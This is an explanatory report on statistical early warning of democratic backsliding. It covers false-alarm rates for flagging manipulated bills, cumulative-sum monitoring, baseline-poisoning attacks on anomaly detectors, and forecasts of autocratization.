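The monitor judges about 95% of all bills correctly, yet fewer than 2% of the bills it flags are manipulated. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of manipulated bills that the monitor catches and *f* the share of innocent bills that it flags, then

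share of flags that are right = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

When manipulation is this rare, lowering *f* increases the share of correct flags much more than raising *s*. If a monitor caught all 10 manipulated bills but still wrongly flagged 5% of innocent ones, only 2% of its flags would be correct. If it caught nine but wrongly flagged only 0.5% of innocent bills, 15% of its flags would be correct.

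If a lawyer needs three hours to review each flagged bill, 509 bills will take over 1,500 hours, or more than nine months of full-time work. False alarms can also do political harm. The Carnegie Endowment describes how uncertainty about whether a government threatens democracy divides democracy's defenders, separates them from the wider public and can discourage people from voting. Early warnings nearly always come during such uncertainty, so a monitor that publishes the full list of 509 could do damage even if it is right about nine of them.

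All this depends on the share of bills that are manipulated, which nobody knows and a random audit would not easily reveal. If one bill in 1,000 were manipulated, investigators who thoroughly examined 200 bills chosen at random would have an 82% chance (0.999^200) of finding nothing. Finding nothing would be fairly good evidence that the share is below 1%, but investigators couldn't tell from it whether the share was one in 1,000 or zero.

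### When a second check helps

Checking the flagged bills again would remove most of the false alarms. If the second check has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, it will keep about eight of the nine manipulated bills and 25 of the 500 legitimate ones. The lawyers would then have about 33 bills to read instead of 509, and one in four would be manipulated. A third such check would raise that share to about 85%, but the three checks together would miss nearly three of the original ten manipulated bills.

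In practice, the two checks' mistakes are likely to overlap. Perhaps 300 of the 500 innocent bills contain a strange definition that would make any careful reader suspicious. If the second check flags all of those and 5% of the other 200, 310 innocent bills remain flagged along with the eight manipulated ones. Fewer than 3% of the remaining flags are then correct, only slightly more than after the first check.

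AI reviewers can make consistent mistakes of this kind. Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, had two models answer V-Dem's questions about the state of democracy. The models mostly agreed with the human experts for many countries. When they differed, one model consistently rated countries as less democratic than the experts did, and the other nearly always rated them as more democratic. Asking the model with the lower ratings twice would mostly repeat its errors. Requiring both models to flag a case before raising an alarm would remove many false alarms, but would also miss real cases that only the model with the lower ratings had flagged.

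A second check is more likely to be independent of the first if it uses a different kind of evidence, such as records of lobbyists' meetings instead of a bill's wording. The two checks' errors may still overlap somewhat, because a big, contested bill tends to contain odd wording and attract many lobbyists.

### Forecasts that someone has scored

Bright Line Watch is one of the few groups warning about threats to democracy that publicly track their false alarms, which it does for its experts' forecasts. Little's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* compares those forecasts with outcomes for 69 negative events, such as deadly violence over election results. The experts gave the events an average probability of about 45%, but only 22% happened. For events in the October 2024 survey, the average probability was 44%, and 11% happened.

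The experts did much better as a group than as individuals. When a single expert gave an event a chance of over 90%, it happened only 61% of the time. The median of all the experts' answers separated the events more clearly:

| Median forecast | Events | Happened |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 40 | 1 |
| 50% to 75% | 13 | About 1 |
| Above 75% | 16 | 13 |

The middle row follows from the other two and the overall rate of 22%. A monitor that alerted whenever the median passed 75% would have raised 16 alarms, three of them false, and missed about two events. Lowering the threshold to 50% would have caught one more event and added about 12 false alarms.

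Little also measured the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting an event as 1 if it occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Individual experts scored 0.20, the median of their forecasts scored 0.17, and the median scored 0.10 after Little adjusted it for pessimism. The adjustment cut one forecast, that President Trump would create a board to remove generals, from 70% to 41%. But Little fitted the adjustment to the same events he scored it on, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

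These results are encouraging, but they come from an easier problem. The base rate was 22% instead of one in 1,000. Somebody had also already thought of each event and written it down, so the experts didn't have to find a change that people were hiding.

### Adding up small changes

A change can also be too small in any one month to justify an alarm but large after two years. Engineers face a similar problem when a factory machine slowly goes out of adjustment, and they deal with it by adding up the deviations. They use this method mainly to detect gradual shifts (Maghsoodloo, 2013, *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*).

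In each period, the monitor takes the observed deviation from the baseline, subtracts a small allowance *k*, and adds the result to a running total. If the total would fall below zero, the monitor sets it to zero. It sounds the alarm when the total reaches a threshold *h*:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + deviation − *k*)

Suppose a monitor counts the bills that a parliament passes within a day of publishing their final text. The baseline is 10 a month, with a standard deviation (the typical size of the random ups and downs) of 4. The monitor measures deviations in standard deviations, so 12 bills counts as +0.5. With *k* set to 0.25, the first five months might look like this:

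| Month | Rushed bills | Deviation | Deviation − *k* | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −0.25 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 14 | +1.00 | +0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 12 | +0.50 | +0.25 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 8 | −0.50 | −0.75 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 15 | +1.25 | +1.00 | 1.25 |

The allowance makes the total drift back towards zero in normal times. The total can't go below zero, so a government that behaves well for ten years doesn't build up credit that would hide misconduct in the eleventh.

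If the number of rushed bills rises to exactly 12 a month and stays there, the total grows by 0.25 each month. With *h* set to 5, the alarm comes after 20 months. In general, without random noise, it comes after *h* divided by (shift − *k*) periods, rounded up:

| Steady shift, in standard deviations | Periods until the alarm |
|---|---|
| 0.25 or less | Never |
| 0.3 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 20 |
| 1 | 7 |
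| 2 | 3 |

A monitor with one figure a year would need 20 years to detect a shift of 0.5 standard deviations. Yearly counts could detect the same change sooner, because random variation partly cancels out over 12 months. Two extra bills a month would shift the yearly total by about 1.7 standard deviations, and the alarm would come in the fourth year. Yearly expert ratings don't necessarily get steadier in this way, because an expert who misjudges a country in January will probably still misjudge it in December.

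The choice of *k* and *h* determines the price in false alarms. The software company JMP sets *k* by default to half the shift that the user wants to detect. SAS, another software company, describes choosing both numbers so that the method runs for a long time without an alarm when nothing has changed, and for a short time when something has. With ordinary random noise from month to month, a standard approximation gives these averages for *k* = 0.25:

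| Threshold *h* | Time to detect a shift of 0.5 | Time between false alarms | False alarms a year from 100 such measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17 months | 12 years | About 8 |
| 8 | 29 months | 62 years | Fewer than 2 |

A serious monitor would follow many measures at once, including court orders, emergency powers and appointments. If it followed 100, each with one false alarm in 12 years, it would have to explain a false alarm about every six weeks. Raising the threshold to 8 removes most of these false alarms but delays the real warning by a year.

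Noise also means that a shift smaller than *k* will eventually trigger the alarm. A shift of 0.2 would trigger it after about four years on average, sooner than if nothing had changed, but an investigator would have trouble telling that alarm from a false one.

Frequent surveys can reveal a change much earlier. Bright Line Watch's surveys showed most of the fall in experts' ratings of US democracy by February 2025, over a year before V-Dem published its figures for 2025.

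Frequent data collection is also expensive to sustain. The Machine Learning for Peace project used more than 120 million news articles to track 20 types of civic event monthly in 65 developing countries. Its *Civic Space* reports that the project lost its funding in February 2025, after the Trump administration cancelled a Defense Department research programme and dismantled the US foreign aid agency. The project's last update covers events up to November 2024. A government that disliked an early-warning system could stop it by not paying for it, without manipulating any data.

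### Making the change look normal

The running total is reliable only if its baseline is, and a patient adversary can change the baseline too. Computer scientists have studied this problem in network security, where a detector learns what normal traffic looks like and flags traffic that doesn't fit.

*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) tested such a detector on data from Abilene, an American research network with 12 main hubs. The detector summarised a week's traffic in four underlying patterns and raised an alarm when later traffic departed too far from them. The simulated attacker aimed to flood one route with traffic unnoticed. It first added junk traffic to that route while the detector was still learning, so the detector learned to treat large swings there as normal.

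| What the attacker added beforehand | Chance that the detector missed the attack |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% |
| 4% more traffic on the route, for a week | 8% |
| 10% more traffic on the route, for a week | 24% |
| Traffic that grew by 5% a week, for three weeks | 50% |

The last strategy is called a "boiling frog" attack, after the story of a frog that doesn't notice its water slowly getting hotter. It works because the detector keeps retraining on recent traffic, so each week's junk makes the next week's junk look normal to it.

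A monitor of rule-making can fail in the same way. Suppose it compares the number of rushed bills with the previous year's and flags any rise of more than 25%. A government that starts with 10 a month and adds 10% every year never triggers it, but after ten years it is rushing through about 26 a month. A comparison with the original 10 would have raised the alarm in the third year, at about 13.

So the simplest defence is a fixed baseline. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* trains a model to predict existing democracy indices from easily observed facts, using only the years before most people think backsliding began, and then applies it to later years. Because the model's standards are fixed in the earlier period, they can't drift along with the experts' standards.

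But a fixed baseline goes out of date. Parliaments pass more emergency measures in a pandemic, and after 20 years an honest legislature may work differently for good reasons, so false alarms will increase with time. Somebody also has to choose the reference period. For the US Democracy Threat Index, Metaculus (2025) added outcomes for 2021 to 2024 as base rates. A reader replied that the questions left out events that would look bad for the Biden administration and that at least one answer was too kind to it. Metaculus said it would reconsider calling Bright Line Watch nonpartisan but defended the group's record, noting that it had also harshly criticised Biden. A monitor that updates its baseline should do so publicly, give reasons and keep the old one running alongside.

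A second defence makes the detector less sensitive to extreme observations. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) presents such a detector, and *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) reports that poisoning had little effect on it. This defence works less well for monitoring institutions. Taking the median of the last ten years, instead of the average, protects a baseline against three or four strange years. It doesn't help if the same government has been in power for seven of those ten years, because its conduct is then typical.

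The survey also reports that Kloft and Laskov showed outside constraints can make poisoning arbitrarily difficult if the defender uses them properly. For a country, the equivalent would be limiting how much the government can contribute to its own baseline. A monitor could leave out the years since the current government took office, or draw the baseline from comparable countries, as long as those countries aren't copying each other's laws.

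An adversary gains less from patience when the baseline is fixed. A government can stay below the allowance indefinitely, but only by keeping the number of rushed bills close to normal. If it rushes many more, it exceeds the allowance and the total starts to climb. This protection applies only to manipulation that shows up in a count. The 2006 clause on US attorneys was a single provision in a single bill, so it would not have affected a count of rushed bills.

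### How long real cases took

The documented cases show how long detection has taken without such a monitor:

| Case | What outsiders didn't know | Time until they noticed | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romania's emergency decree, 2017 | Nothing, once the government had adopted it | Hours | News reports |
| Missing sections of the online US Constitution, 2025 | That an update had cut the text off | One day | Readers saw the gap |
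| US Deficit Reduction Act, 2006 | That the two chambers had passed different texts | One day after the signing | A press article |
| Polish broadcasting bill, 2002 | Who had removed two words, and why | At least nine months | A recorded request for a bribe |
| US attorneys clause, 2006 | Who wanted the clause, and why | About ten months | Officials used it |
| Hungary's budget veto, 2012 | How it could combine with other rules | About a year | A scholar imagined an opposition victory |
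| Fake comments on net neutrality, 2017 | Who had sent them | Four years until the official findings | Emails, invoices and company data |
| Lobbyists' requests in US Senate amendments, 2009 | Where some of the wording came from | Nine years until the journal article | Software that compared texts |
| Errors in local American laws, from the 1970s | That paragraphs were missing | Up to about 50 years | A review before adopting a new system |

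The lags aren't strictly comparable, because some end with the first suspicion and others with a finished investigation. People may have had doubts about the fake comments long before 2021. Several of the cases were innocent or remain disputed.

Still, the quick discoveries involved things that many people could see. Where somebody had hidden their role, outsiders usually had to wait until officials used the rule, a witness came forward or investigators obtained private documents. Only one of the nine was discovered through software, and none through a fall in a democracy score. Anyone hoping for early detection is therefore relying on methods with almost no record of success. This isn't strong evidence against statistical monitoring, since hardly anyone was doing it in these places.

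The table also makes detection look faster than it is, because it leaves out changes that nobody has found. Suppose legislators hide ten clauses a year, and outsiders find half of them after one year and the other half after 30. A researcher who looks back over the last ten years will find nearly all of the first half and none of the second. The average lag in the resulting table will be one year, when the true average is 15.5 years. The table is also more likely to be missing a clause that was designed to last than one that its drafters used at once.

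### Signs that come before backsliding

A monitor could gain time by looking for conditions that tend to come before a change. Jarrett Bell and Sam Greenberg, writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, looked for such conditions in the 23 countries that Freedom House moved to a less free rating between 2013 and 2024. Freedom House is an American organisation that rates countries as Free, Partly Free or Not Free. Bell and Greenberg combined V-Dem's indicators into scores for elections, rule of law, economic opportunity, open debate and civil society, and checked which scores were already lower in 2013 in the countries that later declined.

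Among Free countries, low economic opportunity was the strongest sign of a later decline, while election scores were only a moderate one. Among Partly Free countries, a weak civil society was a sign, but election scores would have predicted nothing. In both groups, the rule of law and open debate were weaker beforehand in the countries that declined. Election scores also fell less than most others after a decline, so monitoring that focuses on elections may reveal little either before or afterwards.

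The analysis compares levels in a single year, so it identifies countries at risk but doesn't show that their scores were falling. Bell and Greenberg stress that they found correlations, not causes. Their method may also exaggerate some of the signals, because a country just above the line between Free and Partly Free probably has lower scores already and needs only a small decline to cross it. The United States counts as stable because it stayed in the Free category, even though it fell from 93 to 83 on Freedom House's 100-point scale over the same years.

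Other research on the economic signal is mixed. Ansell and Samuels (2018) found no clear evidence across countries that inequality, which is related to economic opportunity but distinct from it, damages the quality of democracy. In Turkey, for instance, democracy declined with no apparent change in inequality. A newer study suggests why such findings might conflict. In *Forecast-Necessary Causal Discovery for Nonlinear Political Panel Data*, Coppedge, Zaytsev and Kuskova (2026) analysed 113 countries with a model that lets each factor's effect vary. They kept a relationship only if removing it made forecasts worse. National income passed this test, but the direction of its effect depended on how developed a country already was. A conventional model, which has to assume one constant effect, found no effect in the same data.

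The strongest predictors were civil society, the rule of law and well-established political parties, which partly agrees with Bell and Greenberg. The flexible model's forecasts were about 10% more accurate than those of the best conventional model, which is useful but won't make a vague warning precise.

The order in which institutions decline may be more informative. *Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization* (Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2022) studied all 69 completed episodes since 1900 in which a democracy became substantially less democratic. It compared 31 indicators in pairs and inferred that the one that usually stayed higher during the decline fell later. Checks by courts and legislatures tended to weaken first, then the media and civil society, and elections last. In countries with long democratic experience, the media, universities and civil society tended to decline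 earlier than elsewhere.

This further supports watching the institutions between elections. The United States fits the general order, since its legislative constraints fell steeply in 2025 while its electoral scores held up. V-Dem's founding director, Staffan Lindberg, called the midterm elections "a critical test" (V-Dem Institute, March 2026). If V-Dem keeps to its usual schedule, it will publish its scores for the year of those elections in March 2027.

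Sato and colleagues also found that democracies were more likely to collapse if legislative oversight, legislative investigations or the independence of the election authority declined early. But only seven of the 69 democracies survived, so this comparison rests on very few cases. The study also can't provide a false-alarm rate, because it leaves out countries where a court or legislature weakened briefly and nothing worse followed. The analysis deliberately excludes the time between declines, since the same process can be quick in one country and slow in another. A monitor could therefore use the results to anticipate the next decline, but not to estimate when it will happen.

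*Varieties of Forecasts* (Morgan, Beger and Glynn, 2019) introduced a system that estimates the risk of a serious move towards authoritarian rule in each of 169 countries over the next two years. The V-Dem Institute's *V-Forecast* page gives a base rate of about 4%, or roughly seven countries in any two-year period. This is 40 times the base rate in the example of the 10,000 bills. A monitor with the same error rates as in that example would flag about 14 countries and be right about six of them, so a warning about a country can be much more credible than a warning about a bill from an equally accurate monitor.

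Forecasting a new decline is harder than these figures suggest. Soltani, Springman and Wibbels (2025), in *New Approaches to Forecasting Civil Violence and Geopolitical Crises*, point out that the start of a crisis is harder to predict than its continuation, and that fast-moving data are scarce. They tried to improve forecasts with monthly data from Machine Learning for Peace, which have since stopped. Forecasters aren't always too pessimistic, either. Cincotta (2021), in *Predicting the Rise and Demise of Liberal Democracy*, judged that forecasts for 2010 to 2020 had been surprisingly accurate overall but had overestimated liberalisation. Correcting those forecasts for pessimism, as Little did for Bright Line Watch's experts, would have made that error worse.

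These forecasts could show in which countries to take a flagged clause more seriously, though none of them can identify a manipulated clause. If weak courts and a shrinking civil society meant that 100 of a country's 10,000 bills were manipulated instead of 10, about 15% of the same monitor's flags would be correct instead of 2%. Nobody has yet measured how a country's scores relate to its share of manipulated bills, so the real improvement could be much smaller.
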